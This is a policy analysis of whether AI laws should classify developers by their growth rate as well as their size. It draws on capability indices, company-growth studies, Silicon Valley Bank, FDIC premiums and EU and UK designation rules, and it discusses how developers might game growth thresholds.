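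Counts of output have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. A regulator could still use such a count to tell when a company's way of working had changed, as long as the company didn't reward staff for writing more lines.

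Even a steady pace of progress may depend on AI. Anthropic believes that its staff's use of AI has been a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress, although it sees no clear sign of a dramatic speed-up. If new improvements get harder to find each year, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. A straight line on an index therefore can't show how much of the research AI is doing, or how fast a rival without the same tools would progress.

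A regulator could also look at how well a developer's models do research. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 made the training about 70 times as fast on average, while the older Claude Opus 4 made it about four times as fast.

A regulator learns more from this about the model than about the company that made it. If Anthropic sells access to the model, its competitors can use the same skill, including a start-up that has never trained a large model. Many developers could therefore be about to speed up at once. To learn which will benefit most, a regulator would also need to know how much compute each has for experiments and whether any of them is keeping a stronger model for itself.

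Anthropic's internal test CoBench comes closer to measuring the company. A model is given a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, documents and staff messages, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Other companies can't use this test, because the problems come from Anthropic's own systems, but each could build one like it. A regulator could then follow each company's scores over time, though comparing scores between companies would mean little.

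Tests like this can reveal growth that a general index misses. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes Model 2, a model for internal use only. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, or about a month of progress, but made a big jump on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi guesses that Anthropic hadn't trained it in a broad range of skills. A regulator watching the general index would have seen little progress, even though the model may have been speeding up work on its successors.

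Anthropic says that its measures of research speed lag, so it would have trouble seeing a very recent speed-up. It redacts many of these measures from its public reports but has shown some to outsiders. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists results of Anthropic's internal monitoring among the unpublished evidence METR received. A regulator could ask for the same access in confidence. This would work best for established companies, because a developer founded in 2026 has no 2024 pace to compare with its current one.

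### New tests after a set amount of growth

Developers' early safety policies used growth in effective compute as a signal to test again. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles the number of operations and makes each one twice as useful, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold rise. OpenAI's first framework, later that year, required them after every twofold rise, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise.

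These rules made fast-growing developers test more often without anyone having to classify them as fast-growing. With a fourfold trigger, a developer whose effective compute grew fivefold a year would test about every ten months, while one growing 30-fold a year would test about every five months.

The companies later replaced the numbers with broader standards. Anthropic's 2024 policy still used the fourfold rise as one sign that a model was notably more capable, alongside six months of improvements in post-training. Its current policy requires the company, when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, to publish how the new model changes the analysis. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests for each frontier model the company plans to release, and for agents used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. Google DeepMind now promises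 regular testing without a fixed multiple.

The change makes technical sense because much of the recent improvement has come from post-training and longer reasoning, which are hard to convert into effective compute. But outsiders could at least dispute whether a developer had passed a fourfold rise in effective compute, whereas the company largely decides what counts as "significantly more capable".

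A capabilities index could restore a numerical threshold. If a law required new tests after every gain of 5 points, a developer gaining 14 points a year would test about every four months, and one gaining 20 would test every three months. The rule would have required new tests after the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but not after Model 2's gain of 1.5 points, so it would also need a trigger for a large gain on tests of AI research.

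## Whether growth predicts better than size

For a regulator, the main question is whether knowing a developer's recent growth improves a forecast of its later significance based on present size. Even an accurately measured growth rate may not improve that forecast. Size can mean compute, spending or the score of the developer's best model, as long as the forecasts with and without growth use the same measure.

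The phrase "given a developer's present size" matters because the fastest growers are usually tiny, so growth alone would be a poor guide. A developer's present size and its growth over the past year together determine its size a year ago, so the claim is about developers that are level today but were different sizes a year ago. Suppose two developers both score 140 on a capability index, and a year ago one scored 120 and the other 134. If both kept their pace, the first would be 14 points ahead a year from now. Growth improves the prediction if, over many such pairs, the faster developer usually ends up ahead, even by much less than 14 points.

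### Why growth might add nothing

Part of any measured slope is error, and the error won't repeat. An uncertainty interval 10 points wide, like the one Epoch AI gave for Grok 4, implies a typical error of at least 2.5 points in a score. Two such scores a year apart give a slope with a typical error of about 3.5 points a year. If developers' true slopes typically differ from the average by 4 points a year, the share of an observed difference that is real is:

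4² / (4² + 3.5²) = 0.57

A developer that seems to be gaining 10 points a year more than average is therefore probably gaining about 5.7 more. If the two scores are only three months apart, the typical error rises to 14 points a year and the share of the difference that is real falls to 0.08, so the same developer is probably gaining less than one point more than average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the latest score is too high, it makes the developer look better than it is and its progress look faster.

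New developers often have no growth record. In January 2024, the largest training runs of Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral were equal in size, but growth rates could not have distinguished the three companies because DeepSeek and Mistral did not exist a year earlier.

Some evidence also suggests that spurts of progress reverse. Raman and colleagues' equation implies that when a developer is closer to the leaders than usual, it tends to improve less than usual at its next release. This provides little evidence about newcomers, which haven't yet settled into a usual position.

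Famous cases make growth look like a better predictor than it is. xAI and DeepSeek rose quickly and stayed close to the frontier. Mistral also rose quickly but then fell back, while Meta slipped and then recovered. These four cases are too few to give a success rate, and they were chosen because people remember them.

An invented example shows how the error arises. Suppose 10 of 100 small developers grow tenfold in a year, and two of those 10 later become significant, along with one of the other 90. Two of the three successes were fast growers, which makes growth look like a strong predictor in hindsight, but 80% of the fast growers never became significant. Growth is still informative in this example, since a fast grower's chance of success is 20% and a slow grower's is about 1%. However, studying only the three successes would not reveal either rate.

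### Whether fast-growing companies keep growing

Economists have studied a similar question about ordinary companies for decades. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a company's expected percentage growth doesn't depend on its size, an idea now called Gibrat's law. In its simplest form, each year's growth is also independent of the year before:

ln(size next year) = ln(size this year) + average growth + chance

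If this equation held exactly, past growth would add nothing to a forecast. Two companies of equal size would have the same prospects, however fast each had grown.

The equation doesn't hold exactly. *The Relationship Between Firm Growth, Size, and Age* (Evans, 1987) found that smaller and younger firms grew faster on average in 100 US manufacturing industries. That is a reason to include a developer's age in a forecast, but it doesn't show whether a firm that grew fast last year will do so again.

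Studies of company growth mostly suggest that past growth is a poor guide to future growth. *A Closer Look at Serial Growth Rate Correlation* (Coad, 2007) followed 10,000 French manufacturers for seven years. Growth in one year was positively correlated with growth in the next among larger firms, but negatively among small ones, and small firms with extreme growth in one year were unlikely to repeat it in the next. *Are High-Growth Firms One-Hit Wonders?* (Daunfeldt and Halvarsson, 2015) found that Swedish companies with very high growth in one three-year period between 1997 and 2008 had a very low chance of repeating it. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) found no more persistence in the long-term profit growth of US-listed companies than chance would produce.

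How much this matters depends on what share of a developer's extra growth recurs. Suppose a developer's compute grew tenfold last year while the compute of others its size grew fivefold, an extra factor of 2. If a share r of that extra growth (on a logarithmic scale) recurs next year, and the same share of next year's extra growth recurs the year after, the developer's compute should be 2^(r + r²) times that of the others after two years.

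| Share of extra growth that recurs (r) | Expected size after two years, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| 0 | The same |
| −0.3 | 0.9 times |

The calculations of time to a threshold and catch-up time both assume that r is 1, but Coad's results for small firms suggest that it is below zero.

Growth may persist more at AI developers than at Coad's small manufacturers, at least in compute. Developers commit to chips and data centres well ahead, so this year's growth in compute is often part of a plan with some years left. There is no comparable reason for a jump in a capability score to recur. The research on ordinary companies is therefore a stronger reason for caution when extrapolating capability scores than when forecasting compute from signed contracts.

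### An electronics test of closing gaps

A study of electronic components is more relevant, because it covers technical performance and the progress of runners-up. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues to track 204 capabilities, such as the clock frequency of memory chips. It defines the frontier for each capability as the best level that the top 1% of a year's products had reached so far, and counts an advance whenever the frontier improved by more than about 26% between consecutive observations.

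They then compared two ways of forecasting whether a capability would advance in a given year. The basic forecast used the frontier's level, two measures of its recent change, and the time since its last advance. The fuller forecast added twenty facts about the products and manufacturers behind the frontier. Three of these described the runner-up manufacturer: its gap to the leader, its improvement over three years, and how much of the gap it had closed.

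For each year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted both forecasts to earlier years only and tested them on that year. This gave 2,393 predictions, 262 of them for capabilities that advanced. Each forecast's score was the chance that it gave a higher probability to a capability that advanced than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

The twenty extra facts made the forecasts worse. The score fell by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.074, and it fell in 15 of the 19 years. A different statistical method gave nearly the same result. Leaving out the two worst years, one of which had only four advances to predict, reduced the average loss to 0.024. The fuller forecast was also overconfident. When it gave a capability a 30% to 40% chance of advancing, the capability advanced only 10% of the time.

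This result supports only a narrow conclusion. M'Hamdi and Jeong forecast whether the record would be broken, not who would break it. A runner-up's closing gap might be very useful for predicting who, which is what a regulator of AI developers would ask, even if it is useless for predicting whether anyone will. They also added all twenty facts at once, so the three about the runner-up could have improved the forecast while the other seventeen made it worse. The basic forecast already contained two measures of recent change, so the result isn't evidence that growth in general is uninformative.

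The risk of using many measures with little data also applies to AI. The study's earliest forecasts were based on as few as 55 past observations, and a data set of AI developers would be about as small. A regulator who added growth rates for headcount, funding, chip orders and twenty other measures to a forecast could easily make it less accurate than one based on size alone.

The components also tended to improve in single jumps. In a closer study of 29 capabilities, 49 of 63 bursts of progress lasted only one observed year. In the three years starting with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the total gain. This is partly a result of the method, because progress will usually look slower after a year chosen for its large gain. Still, the pattern resembles Anthropic's jump with Mythos Preview, after which its models went back to improving at their old pace.

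### Silicon Valley Bank

Banking offers better evidence that growth matters, though for a different outcome. Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and when venture capital boomed, its customers deposited the money they had raised. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of its 2023 review of the bank's failure, reports that the bank's assets grew 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the banking industry.

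The Federal Reserve supervises banks in groups by size. Banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets belong to a regional group, and banks above that belong to a group with larger supervisory teams and stricter rules. The dates in the table come from the review, including the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, and the figure for the end of 2020 comes from Fox Business' *Federal Reserve sounded alarm about Silicon Valley Bank's risk management in 2019*.

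| Date | Assets or event |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Federal Reserve raises the threshold for the large-bank group from $50 billion to $100 billion |
| End of 2019 | $71 billion |
| End of 2020 | $114 billion |
| February 2021 | The bank moves to the large-bank group |
| June 2021 | Its average assets pass $100 billion, which brings it under stricter rules, many with transition periods |
| End of 2021 | $211 billion |
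| July 2022 | Stricter liquidity rules begin to apply |
| August 2022 | Supervisors lower its ratings for the first time since at least 2017 |
| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |
| 2024 | Its first stress test by supervisors would have taken place |

As the bank grew, scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The supervision team grew from about eight people to 20 only after the bank had changed groups. Supervisors told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had held back partly because senior officials didn't want them to apply large-bank standards to a bank still below the threshold. The new team also inherited the old team's satisfactory ratings, which made it harder to justify a quick downgrade.

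The Federal Reserve's inspector general reached much the same view, finding that the regional group's approach had not evolved as SVB became larger and more complex, and that the handover between groups was ineffective (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk* reports that supervisors waited to staff the dedicated team until SVB formally passed the threshold in June 2021, although its assets had exceeded $100 billion in December 2020 and it was forecasting more growth.

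A simple growth forecast would have given useful warning. The review's figures imply assets of about $57 billion at the end of 2018. Growth from $57 billion to $71 billion in 2019, if it had continued, would have taken the bank past $100 billion in:

ln(100/71) / ln(71/57) = 1.6 years

That gives a forecast of mid-2021. Growth sped up and the bank got there during 2020, but a forecast made at the end of 2019 would still have given supervisors reason to start preparing.

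The Silicon Valley Bank case is weaker evidence that growth adds predictive value than it looks. A rule that watched every bank above $70 billion would have picked out the bank at the same time without using growth. The case is also well known because the bank failed. The review attributes the failure partly to late classification, but also to the bank's managers, who had put customers' deposits into long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose, and to supervisors, who were slow to act on weaknesses they had already found.

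The review gives a reason growth might be dangerous in itself. One of the bank's directors told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. The Federal Reserve concluded that rapid growth is often a sign of higher risk, and suggested an "entrance exam" for fast-growing banks as they approach stricter standards.

### Growth in the price of deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, had tested this idea on many banks. It charges each bank a yearly premium that depends on the bank's risk of failing. *Assessments* (2016), an FDIC final rule, made one-year asset growth a separate part of the calculation for established small banks, which generally have less than $10 billion in assets and have been federally insured for at least five years.

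To calculate a bank's premium, the FDIC multiplies each of eight measures by a fixed number, then adds the results and a constant. The total is in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent, of an amount roughly equal to the bank's liabilities. The table applies the 2016 numbers to an invented bank whose assets grew by 30% in a year. Only growth above 10% counts, so the bank's growth measure is 20.

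| Measure | Multiplier | Invented bank | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners' rating, from 1 (best) to 5 | 1.519 | 1.8 | 2.73 |
| Capital, % of assets | −1.264 | 10 | −12.64 |
| Pre-tax income, % of assets | −0.720 | 1 | −0.72 |
| Loans and leases in default or close to it, % of assets | 0.942 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Repossessed property, % of assets | 0.533 | 0 | 0 |
| Deposits obtained through brokers, % of assets above 10% | 0.264 | 0 | 0 |
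| One-year asset growth above 10% | 0.061 | 20 | 1.22 |
| Index of how risky its types of loan are | 0.081 | 85 | 6.89 |
| Constant | | | 7.35 |
| **Premium in basis points** | | | **5.77** |

Without the growth, the bank would pay 4.55 basis points. If the premium applied to $1 billion, growing by 30% instead of 10% would cost the bank an extra $122,000 a year. In this formula, 20 percentage points of extra growth raise the premium about as much as having one percentage point less capital.

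The multipliers come from a statistical model of whether a bank will fail within three years. The FDIC estimated it from banks' financial statements and examiners' ratings for 1985 to 2011 and failures from 1986 to 2014. Growth was a statistically significant predictor even with the other seven measures in the model. Some banks wanted the FDIC to replace growth with certain ratings from examiners, but when it tried this, those ratings had no significant predictive value. Among small banks with similar finances, the faster-growing one is more likely to fail, which is close to the question about AI developers.

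It is less clear how much growth improves the forecasts. The FDIC scored its new formula on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For failures in the three years after 2006, the new formula scored 0.70 and the old one 0.35. The old formula had counted growth only in banks that also relied heavily on brokers for deposits. But the new formula changed several other things too, so the improvement can't be attributed to growth alone. The FDIC also scored the new formula on failures it had used to build it, which makes any formula look more accurate. In a fairer comparison, on years not used to build the model, separate measures for growth and brokered deposits did better for 2006 than one measure that combined them, and about as well in most other years, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of growth either.

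The choice of 10% was partly a compromise. According to an FDIC (2016) staff memo, the FDIC first proposed to charge for any growth above zero, then raised the threshold to 10% after banks objected that this would penalise normal growth. About 70% of small banks' yearly growth rates between 1985 and 2014 were below 10%. The measure also excludes growth from mergers and from taking over failed banks. A rule for AI developers would also have to decide whether to count growth from acquisitions, such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI.

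The FDIC's formula predicts which banks will fail, not which will become important. A bank that fails usually stops mattering, so a regulator who applied the result directly to AI would expect the fastest-growing developers to disappear. Some do, as Inflection more or less did. The result is more relevant to how safely a developer operates. If controls also lag growth at AI companies, a developer that has tripled its staff and chips in a year may guard its models less well than a steady one of the same size, whether or not it ever reaches the frontier. That is a plausible reason to watch fast-growing developers, but the evidence for it comes from banks.

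The formula also doesn't apply to banks that have been insured for less than five years. The FDIC sets their rates under separate rules, and when it wrote the 2016 rule, it charged even the soundest of them the highest rate in their risk category. It treated new banks according to their age, without waiting for them to build a record of growth.

### What a test on AI developers would need

A fair test would follow the FDIC's approach, with future significance in place of failure:

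1. Choose a start date and list every developer above some low level of compute or capability, including those that later gave up.
2. Record each one's size and growth using only what people knew on that date. For Epoch AI's figures, this means using the old editions.
3. Fix the outcome in advance, such as having a model within a year of the best two years later.
4. Make one forecast from size and another from size and growth, fitting both to earlier periods only.
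5. Compare their errors, separately for developers that were already leaders and for newcomers.

The last step matters because leaders are easy to predict. A test that pooled leaders with newcomers could show high accuracy for both forecasts and hide any difference between the two forecasts.

The biggest obstacle to testing this is that few newcomers succeed. In the backward test of size, six developers that were below 10^25 FLOP in January 2024 were within a year of the best model by December 2025. Suppose the two forecasts disagreed about four of them, and the forecast with growth was right about three. If neither forecast were really better, the one with growth would still do at least this well 31% of the time. The FDIC, by comparison, had data on about 6,000 established small banks and three decades of failures.

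Researchers could get more information from the same developers by predicting each one's score two years later, instead of only whether it passes a limit. They could also repeat the forecast every quarter, but eight quarterly forecasts would contain much less information than eight forecasts over periods that don't overlap. A regulator with confidential figures on compute and spending could test whether growth in those inputs predicts better than growth in scores, which would be hard for outsiders.

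If anyone has run such a test on AI developers, the result isn't widely known. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will pass a threshold, not which developers will make them. Raman and colleagues came closer by relating each developer's improvement to its earlier gap. Adding the developer's previous improvement to their equation would show whether developers that improve quickly tend to keep doing so. But their sample contains only established developers, so newcomers would need a separate test.

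## How a law could use growth to classify developers

Nobody has shown how well growth predicts a developer's later significance, but a law could still use growth to classify developers if a wrong forecast did little harm. It could use growth in at least four ways, which differ most in how they would treat a laboratory that grows quickly without selling anything.

Suppose a laboratory opens in January 2026 to build general-purpose models. It spends $50 million on development in 2026, $350 million in 2027 and $1.4 billion in 2028, and it has no revenue. On 1 March 2028 it starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would ever classify it as large.

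### Four designs

An automatic growth trigger would place duties on any developer whose development spending grew at least fivefold in a year, which is about the rate at which frontier training compute grows. It would also need a minimum level of spending, say $100 million in the latest year, or it would cover university groups that moved from a small experiment to a bigger one. If the regulator checked every 1 January, the laboratory would qualify in 2028 after sevenfold growth, two months before its big training run. But its spending grows only fourfold in 2028, so it would stop qualifying on 1 January 2029, when it may have just finished its most capable model. The trigger would probably also exempt Anthropic, whose total compute costs grew 3.8-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

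A trigger based on growth in compute would also have missed DeepSeek unless it was set low. DeepSeek's largest known training run at the start of 2024 took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That December it released V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's compute therefore grew about fourfold that year, no faster than the leaders' did. V4-Pro's run, 16 months later, was only about three times as large as V3's. A threefold trigger would have caught DeepSeek in 2024, but also every other developer that was keeping pace with the leaders.

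A law could also create a light reporting tier, which would collect figures without classifying anyone as significant. Every developer of general-purpose models that spent more than, say, $25 million a year would send the regulator a short confidential return listing its largest training run, research compute, spending, chip contracts and test scores. The laboratory would file its first return in January 2027. Its second, a year later, would show sevenfold growth and a contract for the chips it was about to use. Because the returns would include developers that later failed, they would also let researchers test growth as a predictor.

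Drawing on a series of expert workshops in 2023, Toner and Fist thought the most practical first step was to improve the government's knowledge of frontier AI. They describe a registry in which developers would report training compute, test results and safety practices. The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in 2024, under which companies would report quarterly if they planned a training run above 10^26 operations within six months. The proposal never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

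The lighter tier in today's state laws wouldn't show how fast a developer is growing. In Illinois, according to Mondaq, every frontier developer must publish much the same basic facts about a model as in California and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. These duties also begin only at 10^26 operations.

In the third design, an authority designates developers one at a time after weighing a list of criteria, which could include growth. It can consider evidence that is hard to put in a formula, such as a start-up hiring a rival's whole research team. But designation can be slow. The European Commission took almost eight months to designate Apple's iPadOS under the Digital Markets Act. If the authority opened an inquiry of that length when the laboratory filed its second return, it would finish around September 2028, six months after the training run began.

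Finally, a law could cover any developer that meets either a size test or a growth test. If the size test were California's revenue test, the law would still stop covering the laboratory in 2029. If the size test were $1 billion a year in development spending, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause, the growth test would cover the laboratory in 2028 and the size test would cover it from 2029.

| Design | First applies to the laboratory | In 2029 |
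|---|---|---|
| State revenue test, for comparison | Never | Not large |
| Growth trigger alone | 1 January 2028 | Drops out |
| Reporting tier | January 2027, for reporting only | Still reports |
| Designation | About September 2028 | Stays in until the authority removes it |
| $1 billion of yearly spending, or growth | 1 January 2028 | Stays in because of its size |

The combined test gives the best result here because it uses growth only to cover the year or so before a developer passes the size threshold. It would still miss a developer like DeepSeek if that developer's spending grew no faster than its compute. To cover both kinds of newcomer, a law would also have to give the regulator a power of designation, and the regulator would need the returns to use either the test or that power.

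### Competition law that looks ahead

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) already allows classification on a forecast. It places duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. One condition for being a gatekeeper is that a company has an entrenched and durable position, or that it is "foreseeable that it will enjoy such a position in the near future" (quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*).

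The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes thresholds that include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running. After an investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that falls below these thresholds. PYMNTS, a payments news site, finds the Act's phrase about the near future vague, but notes that it would let the Commission act on fast-growing companies before their position became more permanent. Under Article 17(4), which Prighter reproduces, the Commission may apply only some of the duties to a company that isn't yet entrenched.

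The iPadOS decision of April 2024 is the clearest case of the Commission designating a service below the thresholds. iPadOS had too few users to qualify automatically, but the Commission found that it was close to the user threshold and expected the number to rise soon, according to LexBlog (2025). Growth was only a supporting reason. The Commission also found that Apple's position was already entrenched, and Apple was already a gatekeeper for other services. The Commission does not appear to have designated any company solely because it would become entrenched later.

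Past growth mattered more in the case of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which met the numerical thresholds. *Incumbent or Challenger?* (van den Boom, 2024) examines ByteDance's objection that it was a challenger to the established platforms, with a much smaller family of products. The EU's General Court ruled against ByteDance in July 2024. It accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that it had since grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram by number of EU users. The court was judging past growth, which is easier to assess than future growth.

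The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires a longer forecast. Before giving a company "strategic market status", the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must assess the company's market power over at least the next five years. The CMA made its first designations in October 2025, naming Google for search and both Apple and Google for mobile platforms. In the search case, it considered whether AI assistants would erode Google's power during that period and concluded that they wouldn't erode it enough to prevent designation.

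The British forecast is about whether an established company will stay powerful, which is easier to predict than whether a newcomer will become powerful. The Act also requires turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, so it would exclude almost any newcomer. These laws show that an authority can make a forecast part of a legal decision, but they offer almost no evidence that it can identify a rising company in time.

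### Designation in AI law

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
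- results on tests of capability
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

This power suits DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash much better than any growth trigger. The Commission could disregard the model's low compute and rely on its test results and users. It could not use the power on a developer whose best model was still a year away, because the Institute for Law & AI's summary says the model must be one that "has" the capabilities or impact. Parliament and the Council could add a phrase about the foreseeable future, like the one in the Digital Markets Act, but they would also have to let the Commission designate developers, not only models. The Commission doesn't seem to have designated any model below the threshold yet.

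In the United States, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, tells agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The Director sets the qualifying score after consulting other officials. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing.

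The order applies to models still in development, so it could cover the laboratory before release, but only if the laboratory volunteered. It would do less about a future developer like DeepSeek. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that the White House told leading developers in August that it would exclude models with publicly available weights.

No designation under the order is public. The administration finished the framework in August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in October, which left outsiders unsure which models it covered. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that at the end of August the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

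The government has restricted particular models by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps made the scheme voluntary in name only. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Any size test would have covered both companies, so the restrictions are weak evidence of how officials would treat a newcomer.

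### Burdens on newcomers

A growth test would apply mostly to newcomers, since established companies usually grow more slowly. If compliance cost $5 million a year, the laboratory would pay 1.4% of its 2027 development budget, while a company spending $10 billion would pay 0.05%. Investors might then prefer the established company. Growth is also a poor predictor of which companies will become significant, so many of the newcomers paying this cost might never become so.

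ByteDance's argument that it was only a challenger is weaker against a safety law than against a competition law. Competition law tries to help challengers, so treating one as an incumbent can defeat the law's purpose. Safety law tries to prevent harm, and a model that can break into a power company's network is just as dangerous if it comes from a start-up. This justifies duties on newcomers whose models are dangerous, but growth alone doesn't show that a newcomer's model is dangerous.

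A sensible law would attach lighter duties to the growth test than to the size test. The Digital Markets Act does this for companies that are not yet entrenched, and one of its recitals, which Hannes Snellman reproduces, calls for particular care in assessing small and medium-sized ones. A fast-growing AI developer might have to protect its models from theft, report what it plans to train, and let the government test its best model. It would need a full safety framework and an audit only if its model did badly on those tests or it passed the size threshold. If its growth slowed and its models proved unremarkable, the duties could expire after two years. A start-up would then lose some staff time to a wrong forecast, but probably not its funding.

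The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, would prefer that the law not regulate AI development at all. In the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, investing partner Guido Appenzeller describes companies of seven people, mostly with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background, for whom an impact report is a major undertaking. Appenzeller argues that any compute threshold is a "time bomb" because chips keep getting faster. A start-up that builds on a free model may also be unable to find out how much compute or money went into training it.

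If a law must have a threshold, Appenzeller and Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, prefer revenue, because it shows that people are using a product and that its maker can probably afford lawyers. But a revenue threshold can still cover companies they would like to exempt. They mention one that reached annualised revenue of $500 million in about 15 months with few employees, and object that California would put it in the same class as Google and Meta. California would do so only if the company had also begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A growth test would cover such a company sooner, so they would presumably object to it more strongly.

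They would rather regulate harmful uses of AI, whatever the size of the company. This works well for fraud or discrimination, where there is a victim and someone to hold responsible. It does much less about the invented laboratory, which has no customers in 2028 but may have a model worth stealing. Andreessen Horowitz also objects that criminals ignore rules about development, though that is true of rules about use as well. The firm's point about foreign models is harder to answer, because if people can download a capable model from China, heavier duties on American start-ups won't remove it and may lead some of those companies to build on it.

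On balance, the objection about burdens is a good argument against an automatic trigger with full duties, but a much weaker one against requiring a short return, because a company spending $25 million a year already has to know most of the figures it would report.

### Certainty, secrecy and the courts

Companies need to know which rules apply to them. An automatic trigger is fairly predictable, because a developer that has budgeted $350 million after spending $50 million can see a year ahead that it will qualify. Designation is less predictable, and a secret standard is the least predictable. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the classified threshold in the executive order lets the government widen or narrow its review without notice or consultation.

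Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help developers tune their models to pass or fail it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that US export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, with classified methods of assessment. An AI law could likewise publish its growth formula and designation criteria while keeping the test questions secret.

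The regulator would have to store developers' reports securely and limit who could see them, because details of chip contracts and unreleased models would be valuable to competitors and spies. Even the list of covered companies could reveal a developer's spending. If rivals knew that the laboratory had spent $50 million in 2026, they could infer from its appearance on the list in January 2028 that it had spent at least $250 million in 2027. The regulator could avoid this by publishing the list a year late, but the public would then have to wait to learn which developers had extra duties.

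Courts could easily review an automatic trigger, because they would only have to check the figures and the arithmetic. A forecast is harder to review, since a company can't prove that it won't become important. But judges don't have to make the forecast themselves. When a company challenges a designation under the UK's digital markets law, the Competition Appeal Tribunal reviews whether the CMA acted lawfully and rationally, not whether the tribunal would have made the same prediction. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the US Supreme Court ruled that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

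This kind of deference is safe only if the authority has to publish its reasons and let the company respond. The Digital Markets Act gives companies a real chance to respond. In October 2024 the Commission decided not to designate the social network X, although X was thought to meet the numerical thresholds, according to Agence Europe's *EU finally decides not to designate X as ‘gatekeeper’ under DMA*. The US executive order, by contrast, gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

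Without such a check, an official could use a forecast to punish a company. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who fears that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies it is in conflict with. The left-leaning Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model. A forecast about a newcomer would be even easier to abuse than a finding about an existing model, because nobody could disprove the forecast for years.

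### Gaming a growth test

Toner and Fist compare the gaming of compute rules to the way people split bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Growth tests have an additional weakness because a developer can lower its measured growth by spending more in the earlier year. The laboratory's spending grew from $50 million in 2026 to $350 million in 2027. If it paid $17 million of its 2027 bills in December 2026, its spending would be $67 million and $333 million, which is just under fivefold growth. The laboratory would therefore escape the trigger by paying less than 5% of its 2027 spending a few weeks early.

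Quarterly checks would mostly fix this. On 1 April 2028 the regulator would compare the latest twelve months with the twelve before them. December 2026 and January 2027 would both fall in the earlier period, so moving a payment between them would not affect the comparison. The laboratory would gain three months at most, unless it kept moving payments forward every quarter.

If the law measured growth in test scores, a developer could stay below the threshold by delaying a release. Suppose the threshold were a gain of 20 points in a year and the developer had a model 25 points better than its last one. It could release a weakened version that was 12 points better and wait a year to release the full model. A developer with customers would lose many of them to rivals that improve every few months, but one without products would lose little. The law would therefore have to count models that developers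 use only internally, and the regulator would need access to test them.

Restructuring is a more serious problem, because a founder could move the staff and models to a new company that has no earlier year to compare with. The law could prevent this by making the new company inherit the old one's record. For a developer that is actually new, the law could drop the growth requirement and use only the $100 million minimum until there are two years of figures, much as the FDIC has separate rules for new banks.

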